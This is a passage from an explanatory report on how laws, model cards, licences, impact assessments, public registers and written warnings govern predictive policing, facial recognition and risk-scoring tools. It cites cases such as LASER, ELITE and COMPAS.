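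The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Some cities and counties, including Oakland and Seattle, require the elected council to approve surveillance tools. Before buying or using a tool under a typical ordinance, the police must publish a proposed use policy and a report on the tool's likely effects, explain both at a public meeting and get the council's approval. They must then report every year on how they used the tool.

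This approach lets residents object before a city spends its money, and it involves people who do not answer to the police chief. It would have forced Chicago's police to disclose that district commanders could consider the scores when choosing people for enhanced prosecution. But a city ordinance does not bind the county sheriff, the state police or federal agencies. A council can also approve a harmful tool, or lack the expertise to see the problem.

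In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies should presume that law enforcement's risk assessments of individuals are high-impact. They must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, keep human oversight and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. They must stop using a system that does not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

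"Principal basis" leaves a loophole somewhat like the one "solely" leaves in Europe. An agency may argue that its officers make the decision and the list only helps them, even when they take most of their cases from the top of it. Both terms are most effective against systems that act without human involvement, but in Chicago, Pasco County and Woodburn, people carried out every step after the ranking.

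Under the US Constitution, federal, state and local police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly. This means they need specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. Courts have not settled whether a high risk score can be one of those facts.

The police's own guidance has been inconsistent. Despite the warning on the standard LASER bulletin, other LASER material quoted in Andrew Ferguson's slides for the National Academies said that officers who saw a listed person "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate". Mourtgos told the National Academies workshop that police leaders have very little guidance on such questions. He also warned that an officer who sees a high threat score may be quicker to use force.

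A lawyer defending the use of scores could cite *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000). The Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area does not justify a stop on its own but can count alongside other facts, in that case running away from the police. A high score might likewise count alongside other facts without being enough on its own.

This argument is weak for a score like Chicago's. Even in the highest tier, the 35% chance of shooting someone or being shot over 18 months averages less than 0.1% a day, and part of that is the chance of being the victim. Such a score is almost no evidence that a person is committing a crime when an officer sees them. Ferguson thinks scores should play no part in reasonable suspicion.

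Courts may seldom decide the matter, because under another Supreme Court ruling, *Whren v. United States* (1996), a genuine traffic offence justifies a stop whatever the officer's real motive. When the Border Patrol asks local police to find a reason to pull over a flagged driver and they find such an offence, the offence justifies the stop and nobody has to defend the flag in court.

### Who enforces the rules, and against whom

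| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | National authorities and courts | Exempt |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 46 European states, including Britain | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights | Covered, but states get more leeway |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Mostly the agencies themselves and the White House | National security systems are exempt |
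| US Constitution | All levels of US government | Courts | Covered, but secrecy makes cases hard to bring |
| Approval ordinances | The agencies of one city or county | The council, and in some places residents who sue | Federal agencies are outside their reach |

Breaking one of the AI Act's bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement highly fragmented and decentralised. Each member state also decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a police force that used a banned tool could face no fine even if the company that sold it faced a large one.

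The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them only since August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most member states at a consultation saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because they had too little experience to judge the list.

The public will not be able to help much with checking. Suppliers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries about policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. Britain, which is outside the EU, relies more on voluntary openness. Its central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, which is why so much is known about DWP's model. Police forces do not have to, and had published only two such records by 2025 (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues,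 2026, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*).

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and this exemption matters most for repression. A police force would break the ban if it used AI to rank an opposition party's donors by their likelihood of committing crimes, based solely on their profiles. An intelligence service could run the same program on the same data without breaking the ban, and the donors would have to rely on the constitution or the convention. They would usually have to find out that the list existed before they could sue under either.

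### Prohibit, pause or regulate

People who want a full ban object to scoring people for future crimes, however accurate the scores are. According to Warso, the EU's data-protection authorities argued in 2021 that having a computer classify someone's future behaviour "independent of one's own free will" offends human dignity. Two committees of the European Parliament proposed banning predictive policing because it violated the presumption of innocence as well as human dignity. The ban in the final AI Act was narrower than either had wanted, because it covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits.

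In his recommendations to the National Academies, Ferguson wrote that police should not adopt person-based predictive policing until someone can show that its data, the action that follows and its effects reduce crime. He found no such tool that had worked reliably at scale by 2024. Even with that evidence, he would not let arrests, stops or other police-initiated actions raise a person's score, and would require audits for errors and racial bias.

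Judged by this standard, the V100 programme in London avoids much of the feedback that Ferguson worries about, because its scores come from reports by victims and witnesses. But he could reasonably ask for a comparison with similar men whom the police left alone before accepting that the programme reduces crime.

In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing by law. The council was allowed to lift the ban for a tool if peer-reviewed research supported the tool and it protected civil rights.

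Supporters of regulated use think a ban or pause would remove useful tools along with bad ones. Abt suggested to the National Academies workshop that people should welcome technologies that narrow government intrusion and look more closely at those that widen it. By that test, a short list that replaces sweeping patrols is better than cameras that record every driver. Mourtgos cited a large survey in which Americans generally supported algorithmic policing, with more support for its use by local agencies than by the federal government.

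People who have spent longer on the question may be more selective. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics in Britain for a day. Mixed groups rated 13 police uses of AI as green (low risk), amber (acceptable only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). The discussion focused on racial bias, but the groups kept returning to whether a tool worked and who would benefit.

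| Use | Groups that rated it | Red ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive profiling of individuals | 4 | 4 |
| Advice on whether to continue an investigation | 5 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 5 | 2 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 3 | 0 |
| Live face recognition | 3 | 0 |

Predictive profiling was the only use that every group rejected, and they objected to its premise rather than to how police might carry it out. Most participants came through the network of a police programme on racial disparities, so they do not represent the public or the police as a whole. Still, half of them worked for the police, and the groups were quite willing to accept other controversial tools, including live face recognition. They were stricter on profiling than the EU, which allows much individual profiling and treats predicting victims as high-risk but legal.

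Better evidence would not satisfy people who reject the premise, but it could persuade Ferguson. His moratorium would make some of that evidence hard to collect. Researchers can test whether a score predicts violence by tracking what happens to the people on the list, without showing the score to any officer. But to learn whether police visits prevent violence, they have to send officers to some of those people and not others, which a strict moratorium would forbid.

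## What do model cards, licences and impact assessments do, and who enforces them?

Many of the legal duties described above require written documents, such as a technical document, an impact assessment or a use policy. Researchers and companies also write documents that no law requires. All of these are documentation-based mitigations, which are safeguards that consist of written statements about a tool's purpose, limits or permitted use.

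Model cards take little time to write. For an experiment in *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) wrote detailed descriptions of 42 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each description took about 40 minutes.

A document cannot block a search or delete a record. Someone has to read it and then act, and who that is depends on the document:

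| Document | What it contains | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Researchers' account of the harm their method could do | Reviewers, before publication |
| Model card | What a model is for, how well it works and which uses are out of scope | Buyers, users and auditors |
| Use-restricting licence | Permission to use a model, except for certain purposes | The owner of the model, in court |
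| Impact assessment | Whom a system may harm and how its owner will reduce the harm | Data protection officers, regulators and courts |
| Public register | Basic facts about each system that an agency uses | Legislators, journalists and people who sue |

### Ethics statements in research papers

Many ranking methods start as research, so a paper is the first chance to write about their misuse. According to *Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, evaluates submitted papers for ethical concerns, and the Association for Computational Linguistics gives researchers a checklist. Reviewers can ask for changes or reject a paper, but they have no control over the code once it is public.

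Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language researchers about misuse in the spring of 2022. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their work, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, taken by 22.7%, was choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Others wrote ethics statements or limited access to their work. People who worry about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the share of all researchers who do nothing may be higher. Habits may also have changed since ChatGPT appeared later that year.

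The researchers thought about misuse mostly when choosing a project and writing it up. They thought about it less after submitting the paper, although the dangers are often easier to see once the program is finished.

Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist of eight questions, including whether companies or governments could use the work for surveillance. Almost anyone who writes a program that sorts text or links records would have to answer yes, and the checklist attaches no consequence to that answer. It also includes whether an ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it. A board can refuse, but most boards consider harm to study participants and rarely consider effects on society. A proposed "ethics and society review" would examine those effects when researchers submit a proposal, before they build anything. In a trial, it influenced what the researchers proposed.

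A paper can also leave people out of its description altogether. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer-vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely, and found that 90% involved extracting data about humans. Yet many of the documents called people "objects". One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". A paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure include "person sitting".

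This may be habit rather than concealment, since a program that can outline a car can often outline a pedestrian in the same way. Either way, a reviewer who skims such a paper to check for surveillance will find nothing about people.

The study, which has since appeared in *Nature* according to Trinity College Dublin, also examined patents that cited the papers. Among papers that a patent later cited, the share cited in surveillance patents rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. Kalluri and colleagues classed a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms, and many patents never become products. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the field's methods could be used than of how much surveillance they caused.

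### A card for an invented tool

A model card comes with the finished model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed the format, suggests sections on the model's details, intended use, performance and data, among others. The intended use section has a heading for out-of-scope uses.

Suppose a small vendor sells tax offices a tool that looks for shell companies by their connections to known ones. The vendor has tested the tool on 50,000 companies, of which 500 were shells. A short model card for the tool might contain the lines below.

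| Line in the card | What it could prevent | What it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Use: to rank registered companies so that tax inspectors can choose which to examine | An honest office buying the tool for the wrong job | A manager finding a new job for it a year later |
| Out of scope: ranking private individuals, charities, trade unions or political parties | Careless use by staff who had not seen the difference | Deliberate use by a government that wants such a ranking |
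| Test result: 80 of the top 200 companies were shells, and 300 of the top 5,000 | Inspectors treating every company on the list as guilty | Audits of the 120 honest companies in the top 200 |
| Known weakness: family firms that share directors score too high | Some needless audits, if inspectors check for family ties | The high scores themselves |
| Seed set: 640 companies that courts have found to be shells. To update it, replace the seed file | Errors from an outdated seed set | Repurposing, which needs the same step |
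| Contact: report misuse to the supplier | Further misuse, if an employee reports it and the supplier can act | Misuse that everyone in the office supports |

The test result is probably the most useful line. It gives a precision of 40% for a list of 200 and 6% for a list of 5,000, so an inspector who reads it has good reason to keep the list short. The line on seeds helps honest and dishonest offices equally, because both need to know which file to replace.

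The out-of-scope line would not stop the new head of the tax office in the earlier example from ranking the opposition's donors. But it could help an employee who wants to refuse, and it would make it harder for the head to tell a later inquiry that nobody knew the tool was unsuitable.

All these lines describe the tool, but many people who act on a candidate list never see the tool. Chicago's risk scores reached prosecutors without any guidelines, and Dutch tax staff exported suspicions to spreadsheets. When an inspector e-mails a bank a spreadsheet of the top 200 companies, the bank will see the 40% figure only if someone has included it in that spreadsheet.

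### What published cards contain

The model cards that developers publish are usually incomplete. In October 2022, Liang and colleagues found that fewer than half of nearly 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Only 17.4% of the cards had a section on limitations. Of the cards with a section on uses, 8.1% discussed misapplications, such as malicious use or use in high-stakes situations. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations.

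Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It found documented limitations for 16.7% of them and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8%. Implausibly, it found no statement of intended use for any model, so it evidently misses some of what developers write. Still, its figure for limitations is close to the one from 2022. Between the two measurements, the site had grown from about 75,000 models to almost 3 million.

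*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, found that roughly 60% of the 100 cards it examined included out-of-scope uses. The difference from 8.1% probably reflects the choice of cards and the counting method more than a change in documentation habits. The cards often mentioned safety evaluation and limitations but rarely gave details.

Automation may soon increase model card coverage without developers taking much more care. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes how a language model can write a card, including the out-of-scope section, from the files a developer has published. When the researchers withheld the scientific paper about a model, many more sections of its card came out empty. A generated card therefore seems to depend heavily on what the developers have already written, and may omit misuses they never considered.

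Liang and colleagues found that software for building models had used a template to write roughly 85% of the sections on environmental impact in model cards. They welcomed this because it made developers aware of their models' energy use. An automatically generated list of forbidden uses could also remind developers of a danger, but a filled-in section would no longer be a sign that anyone had thought about the question.

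Liang and colleagues added 42 model cards to popular models, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models that got no new card. This suggests that people notice cards and prefer models that have them. The experiment did not cover what people did with the models after downloading them.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A model card gives advice, but a licence lets a developer who owns the rights to a model forbid certain uses as a condition of copying it. The developer can in principle sue anyone who breaks that condition. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued for such licences. Typical clauses forbid deceiving people, harassing them, spreading malware or breaking the law, though the last would not restrain a government that had changed the law first.

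McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences restricted how the model could be used. That is about 79,000 models, or less than 5% of all those examined. The share of licences with such restrictions had been above 20% around the start of 2024, so other licences seem to have grown faster, though the two counts may define restrictive licences differently. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found that restrictive licences were the second most common type by number of models, but the fourth by downloads.

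Licence restrictions tend to disappear when someone builds a model into a program. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Licences written for AI models, many of which restrict use, commonly require anyone who builds on the model to pass the terms on. Among the links from models with these licences to projects, only 0.4% kept a licence of that kind. Most of the others ended in ordinary open-source licences that allow any use. Across all kinds of licence, 35.5% of the links from models to projects broke the model's terms.

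Most of the projects that dropped a model's licence may do nothing that the original developer would object to. The harm comes when another person downloads one of these projects and has no way of knowing that the model's licence banned certain uses.

Much of this is probably carelessness, since developers also neglect standard open-source licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets with such licences from major organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and found both the copy and the notice in only seven.

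Enforcement is weaker still, and there seems to be no public case of a developer enforcing such a clause against a police force or a surveillance company. A developer would first have to discover the misuse, and McDuff and colleagues call the tools for this "severely lacking". A program can detect a restricted model in public code but not what people use it for, and police forces seldom publish their code. The developer would then need money for a lawsuit. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* gives the example of a large corporation that breaks the terms of an independent developer with few resources. Such a developer would have no better chance against an interior ministry.

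Meta does have the money, and its Llama models carry use restrictions. One of them nevertheless ran the Chinese monitoring tool described earlier.

Some programmers also reject these licences on principle, because free software, as they define it, lets anyone run a program for any purpose. They argue that a developer who bans surveillance sets a precedent for another to ban use by journalists. McDuff and colleagues accept that use restrictions contradict this freedom, but argue that developers want the restrictions anyway. They point out that people had created more than 300 custom licences with a free online generator in 14 months.

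### Impact assessments

The office that will use a tool normally writes the impact assessment, so the assessment can cover things the developer doesn't know, such as who will see the list and what will happen to the people on it.

For example, London's V100 assessment included a concern about councils reading the police marker and the data protection officer's request for an evaluation before any wider sharing. Both came while the force could still easily change its plans.

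The Dutch tax office's draft assessment identified the problems with its fraud register just as well, but by then thousands of employees could already open the register, and the office kept using it for another year. The regulator later fined the office, partly for consulting the privacy officer too late and for not specifying the register's purpose in advance. Missing paperwork can therefore be punished, but in this case the fine came two years after the register had closed.

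Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ICE's ELITE tool. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Loftus that the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse. DHS may have written an assessment and kept it secret, but it did not answer Loftus's questions.

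Such an assessment would have covered who could use the app. ICE hired more than 12,000 people in a rush, and thousands started work before their background checks were complete. According to five ICE officials, every deportation officer gets a phone with ELITE on it. One officer from the hiring wave said new recruits could open the app without full clearance. Anyone who had to write down who would have access, and why, would probably have noticed this problem before it happened.

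The older Palantir platform that ICE uses to manage cases has a published assessment. The ACLU used it to show that the platform also lets staff "perform investigative research" to build cases against people. Outsiders have no such document for ELITE.

ELITE may also come under an older American law on comparing databases. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, explain that agencies need a formal agreement to match people's records in a programme covered by this law. They must also notify the people concerned and let them check the information before acting against them. There is no public record of such an agreement for ELITE, nor any clear sign that ICE notified anyone. An outside lawyer cannot determine whether the law covers ELITE without knowing which databases ICE matches and how.

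### Public registers

American agencies must publish an inventory of their AI systems every year. DHS put ELITE into operation on 7 June 2025, but the tool was missing from the inventory that summer. It first appeared on 28 January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) and Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026). By then ICE had been using it for almost eight months. The Woodburn raid took place during those months, while the tool was still unlisted.

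The White House rules described earlier presume that a law-enforcement tool such as ELITE is high-impact and needs extra safeguards, but they let the agency decide otherwise. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact, on the grounds that its outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and were not a principal basis for decisions about anyone.

Elsewhere in the same entry, DHS describes the outputs as "enriched leads" that officers review and share between offices to coordinate operations. An address becomes a lead when ICE attaches it to a person it may want to deport. The word "address" leaves people out of the description, much as "object" does in a computer-vision paper.

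The label fits the wording of the rule if officers check every lead before acting, as DHS says they do. The testimony from Oregon makes that hard to accept for ELITE as a whole.

Such exemptions are common. In January, DHS listed 51 active systems as high-impact and exempted another 46 that it should have presumed were high-impact. The practice predates the current administration. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the department first classified 33% of its systems as affecting rights or safety in 2024, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended up at about 20%.

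Systems that keep the high-impact label may still lack the required paperwork. ICE had been using Mobile Fortify, the face-recognition app from the Woodburn raid, since May 2025, but in January 2026 it had not finished the impact assessment, the monitoring plan or an appeals process. The White House had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements by 3 April. DHS published its updated AI inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS had filled in most of the missing sections but did not explain what had happened to the systems between April and July.

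Other entries had become shorter. Customs and Border Protection lowered the risk rating of an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had described. ICE reclassified its licence-plate tool as a pilot, which exempts it from most requirements, and deleted the fields on risk. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, complained that when DHS lowers a system's risk rating, "the file gets thinner". An agency that rates a tool as risky has to do more work and publish more about it, so it has a reason to choose the lower rating.

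The inventory was still useful. Bowman could see the deletions because DHS had published the earlier version. The July update also showed that ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", a ranking tool in use since 2019 that rated immigrants from one to five by how likely they were to disappear before their cases ended. DHS had to disclose that the tool existed, but did not have to prove to anyone that it was fair.

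City registers have a similar weakness. New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology. The city's inspector general for the police must check compliance. In a 2022 review, the inspector general found that the police had covered several technologies with a single policy and repeated general wording from one policy to the next. Almost any practice would fit such wording, so an auditor can do little with it.

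### When a document has force

One argument for these documents is that much of the criticism of ranking tools depends on them. Outsiders know how the V100 score works because the police wrote it down, and they know from DWP's documents that its model referred older claimants too often. A stated purpose also lets critics compare how a tool is used with how it was meant to be used, as Palantir's account of ELITE did. Without that account, ICE could have called any use the intended one. In court, a written warning can help show that an office knew about a danger and went ahead.

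A warning in a model card can also protect the supplier that wrote it. A supplier that lists political parties as out of scope can sell its tool to an authoritarian government and, if the government uses it against those parties, say that it advised against doing so. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 12% across all models. Kaffee and colleagues mention a related criticism, that checklists shift responsibility away from the people who make the software.

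Critics add that a model card's authors cannot list uses they have not imagined. The inventors of PageRank were thinking about websites, and even a careful card from them would probably not have mentioned Austrian company directors. People who intend harm have little reason to read a card, and honest users may not follow its warnings. Licences get lost when others copy the model. A form can also replace the work it was meant to record. DHS did not have to test ELITE or assess its effects under the White House rules because of two sentences about address data.

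Both sides describe real documents, but the documents differ largely in who reads them and when. The V100 data protection officer read the plans before the force had shared the data. The Dutch regulator could impose a fine, but only after the register had caused harm. Nobody outside DHS had to approve the label on ELITE. Enforcing a licence depends on a developer who usually cannot see the misuse, and a conference reviewer has no authority after publication.

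The wording also affects whether an auditor can check the description. An auditor can check "640 companies that courts have found to be shells" against the seed file, but can't test "supports enforcement priorities" because it would be true of almost any list.

These conditions suggest how the tax office could make the invented card more than advice. It could copy the lines on seeds and out-of-scope uses into its contract with the supplier, and let an outside auditor open the seed file every three months. If someone had replaced the 640 shell companies in the file with 640 donors to the opposition, the auditor would notice within a few minutes. This would protect the donors only if the auditor could report the swap to a court or parliament, because the head of the tax office would already know about it.

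## Do written warnings and use policies change what users do?

Few offices have an auditor who checks the seed file every three months. Most rely on a tool's users to read and follow its warnings. The Los Angeles police relied on users in this way with the bulletins in Operation LASER, a programme that ranked people by points.

### A warning on a police bulletin

Each bulletin showed a listed person's photograph, address, cars, arrest history and recent contacts with the police. Officers were to see it at roll call and could open it on the computers in their cars. The standard version carried a notice that the city attorney's office had approved in 2011. According to the notice, the person was "not wanted at this time", and officers needed "additional specific facts" before they could detain or arrest that person. An officer who thought the person matched a suspect in a crime report had to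 call the detective coordinator for that crime before doing anything else.

This was a relatively good warning because it was on the same page as the name and gave officers something to do instead of making a stop. But other LASER documents weakened it. The guidance mentioned earlier, under which officers "may stop" a listed person, added that stops should be "constitutional and legal" in "many situations". The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General wanted this changed to all situations. The guidance also left staff to decide what counted as violent crime, gun use or gang membership.

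Some officers may never have seen the approved wording. Only nine of the 16 police areas that sent bulletins to the inspector general used the standard format with the warning. Others had changed it, in some cases putting several people on one sheet and leaving out the reasons for their arrests. One area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person. Later versions advised them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", but didn't make clear that they needed a separate legal reason for the stop. An officer who followed that advice could easily have made the kind of stop that the city attorney's notice was meant to prevent.

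It is much harder to tell whether officers who did see the warning obeyed it. The department's database held 2,250 updates on the 637 people who had been on the list. About 14% described traffic or pedestrian stops and 34% described arrests. These figures don't prove that officers ignored the warning, because an officer could have stopped a listed man for running a red light and an analyst could have added the stop to the database afterwards. The inspector general could not determine, for about half of all the updates, whether LASER had prompted them.

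Other figures suggest that the list had little effect on most people. Nearly 30% of the people on it had no updates. When officers went looking for someone to check on parole or probation terms or to make contact, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. One misconduct complaint and one use of force appeared to be connected with the list. But people are unlikely to complain about a list they don't know they are on, and only four of the eight areas the inspector general visited sent letters to tell them.

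Comparing stops in the nine areas that used the warning with stops in the other seven would not show the warning's effect either, because the areas also differed in how they chose people and what they did about them. The warning may have prevented hundreds of stops, but it may not have prevented any.

### Arrests based on a lead

The effect of written policies is easier to test with face recognition. Police policies usually let officers treat a match as an investigative lead but require them to find other evidence before they arrest anyone, and a case file can show whether they did.

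The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of arrests it had led to, and 23 of those had kept enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases breaking the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

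The figure of 15 counts departments, so a department that made one careless arrest among a hundred careful ones counts the same as a department that never checks anything. The sample also leaves out departments that keep poor records or refused to share them, and those departments may be worse. The investigation is good evidence that a written policy often fails to prevent what it forbids, but it cannot show how much the policies achieve, because officers might have made even more careless arrests without them.

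Christopher Gatlin's case involved more than one written caution. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Months later, a transit detective, Matthew Shute, ran a still from a blurry video through software that searched more than 250,000 mug shots. The attacker in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask. The software's manual required a high-quality image. The city's policy described face-recognition results as "nonscientific" and barred their use as "the sole basis for any decision".

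The software returned several names, and Shute settled on Gatlin. Officers then showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man. After a second detective encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, he changed his mind and picked Gatlin. His identification was the only evidence against Gatlin besides the software's result. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges. Shute said in court that he did not think this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

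Officers in such cases may know the rule. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a false facial recognition match. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer testified that an arrest based on a match required corroboration and that there had been none. The officer testified more than two years after the arrest, so the testimony does not prove that the officer had the rule in mind at the time.

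Some departments also interpret the rule loosely. The Washington Post reported that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. One defendant pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open in January 2025. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use "common sense" when they compare faces, which implies that an officer's own comparison of two photographs counts as corroboration.

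Police can do better when they gather evidence beyond a face recognition match. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used face recognition but also gathered phone locations and social media posts, and they obtained more than 1,200 convictions.

### Why a line-up may not corroborate a match

In Gatlin's case the police could claim that they had not relied on the software alone, because a witness had also picked him from a photo line-up. Several other wrongful arrests also followed a software match and then a photo line-up. A line-up held after a match is weaker evidence than it seems, even if the witness has a good memory and no detective interferes.

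In an ordinary line-up, the police usually suspect someone for a reason other than looks, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If the suspect is innocent, they should resemble the criminal no more than the "fillers", the people in the other photographs, do. A witness who guesses among six photographs will therefore pick the innocent suspect about one time in six.

Face recognition changes this because the software chose the suspect for looking like the criminal, while the fillers don't come from such a search. The suspect's picture is therefore likely to look more like the criminal than any of the others, as the ACLU of Minnesota explains. A witness with an accurate memory may pick it for that reason. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Washington Post that "of course" witnesses are going to pick the suspect.

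Invented figures can illustrate how much evidence is lost. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time in an ordinary line-up, but 60% if that suspect is a lookalike found by the software. Before the line-up, the detective thinks the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to 89% in the ordinary line-up, but only to 57% in the one with the lookalike.

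A policy that forbids using a face recognition match as the "sole basis" for an arrest still permits the arrest if a witness picks out the same person. The match and the witness's identification count as two pieces of evidence, even though both only indicate who looks most like the person in the picture.

Officers who compare the photographs themselves add even less. Maryland detectives who suspected Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, of bank fraud compared the photographs and decided that the two faces looked similar. Yu and Wessler describe in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* how the detectives got her name. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with her name and photograph.

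Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was already a suspect in the first county. Any warning that came with the original result had been lost by then, along with any sign that software was involved.

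### How many wrongful arrests

In January 2025 the Washington Post knew of eight people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. Yu and Wessler named 14 in spring 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 in June.

At least one more case has come to light since. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in Florence, the Kentucky town with the four uncorroborated cases, over a 2024 arrest for check fraud. Kentucky was not among the states on the ACLU's June list, so the total is at least 16. It may be 17, because Yu and Wessler leave out Jason Vernau, whom the Washington Post counted. The software correctly identified Vernau as the man in the bank's video, but he was cashing a legitimate check for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip.

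These cases are too few and too haphazard to show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest. Nobody knows how many searches police run, and in January 2025 only seven states had laws that explicitly required them to disclose the use of such tools. A person who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail may never learn that police used software to identify them. The cases do show that police often skipped simple checks, such as asking where the suspect was that day. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the picture was not visibly pregnant.

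### Testing a warning on bail decisions

An experiment can do what police records cannot, which is to give some people a warning and others none. The best-known test concerns COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider these scores at sentencing, provided that the report to the judge included a set of cautions. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (2025) quotes them:

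- The company treats the way it weighs each factor as a trade secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies had raised doubts about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested these warnings on 878 Americans who had experience of jury service. The participants decided whether to grant bail in past cases drawn from a set of fifty. The researchers already knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

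The warnings changed how likely participants thought a defendant was to reoffend and how confident they were, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the people who went on to reoffend. The results were much the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language and added that the predictions were not very accurate.

People can change their estimates without changing their decisions. Suppose a participant refuses bail to anyone they think is more than 40% likely to reoffend. The program rates a defendant as high-risk, and the participant puts the chance at 70%. After reading the warning, the participant trusts the program less and lowers the estimate to 55%. That is still above 40%, so the participant still refuses bail.

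A stronger treatment, which combined feedback on answers, payment for correct ones and striking graphic warnings, made participants follow the machine less often, but they tended to reject its advice when it was closer to the truth. The warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* described the program's general weaknesses, and knowing that a program is often wrong does not help anyone spot which of its predictions are wrong.

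*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the Wisconsin court eased its concerns about COMPAS without reducing the harm. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment only partly supports it, because the participants were lay people deciding about strangers on paper, whereas judges decide many cases and may learn from them.

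### Automation bias in face matching

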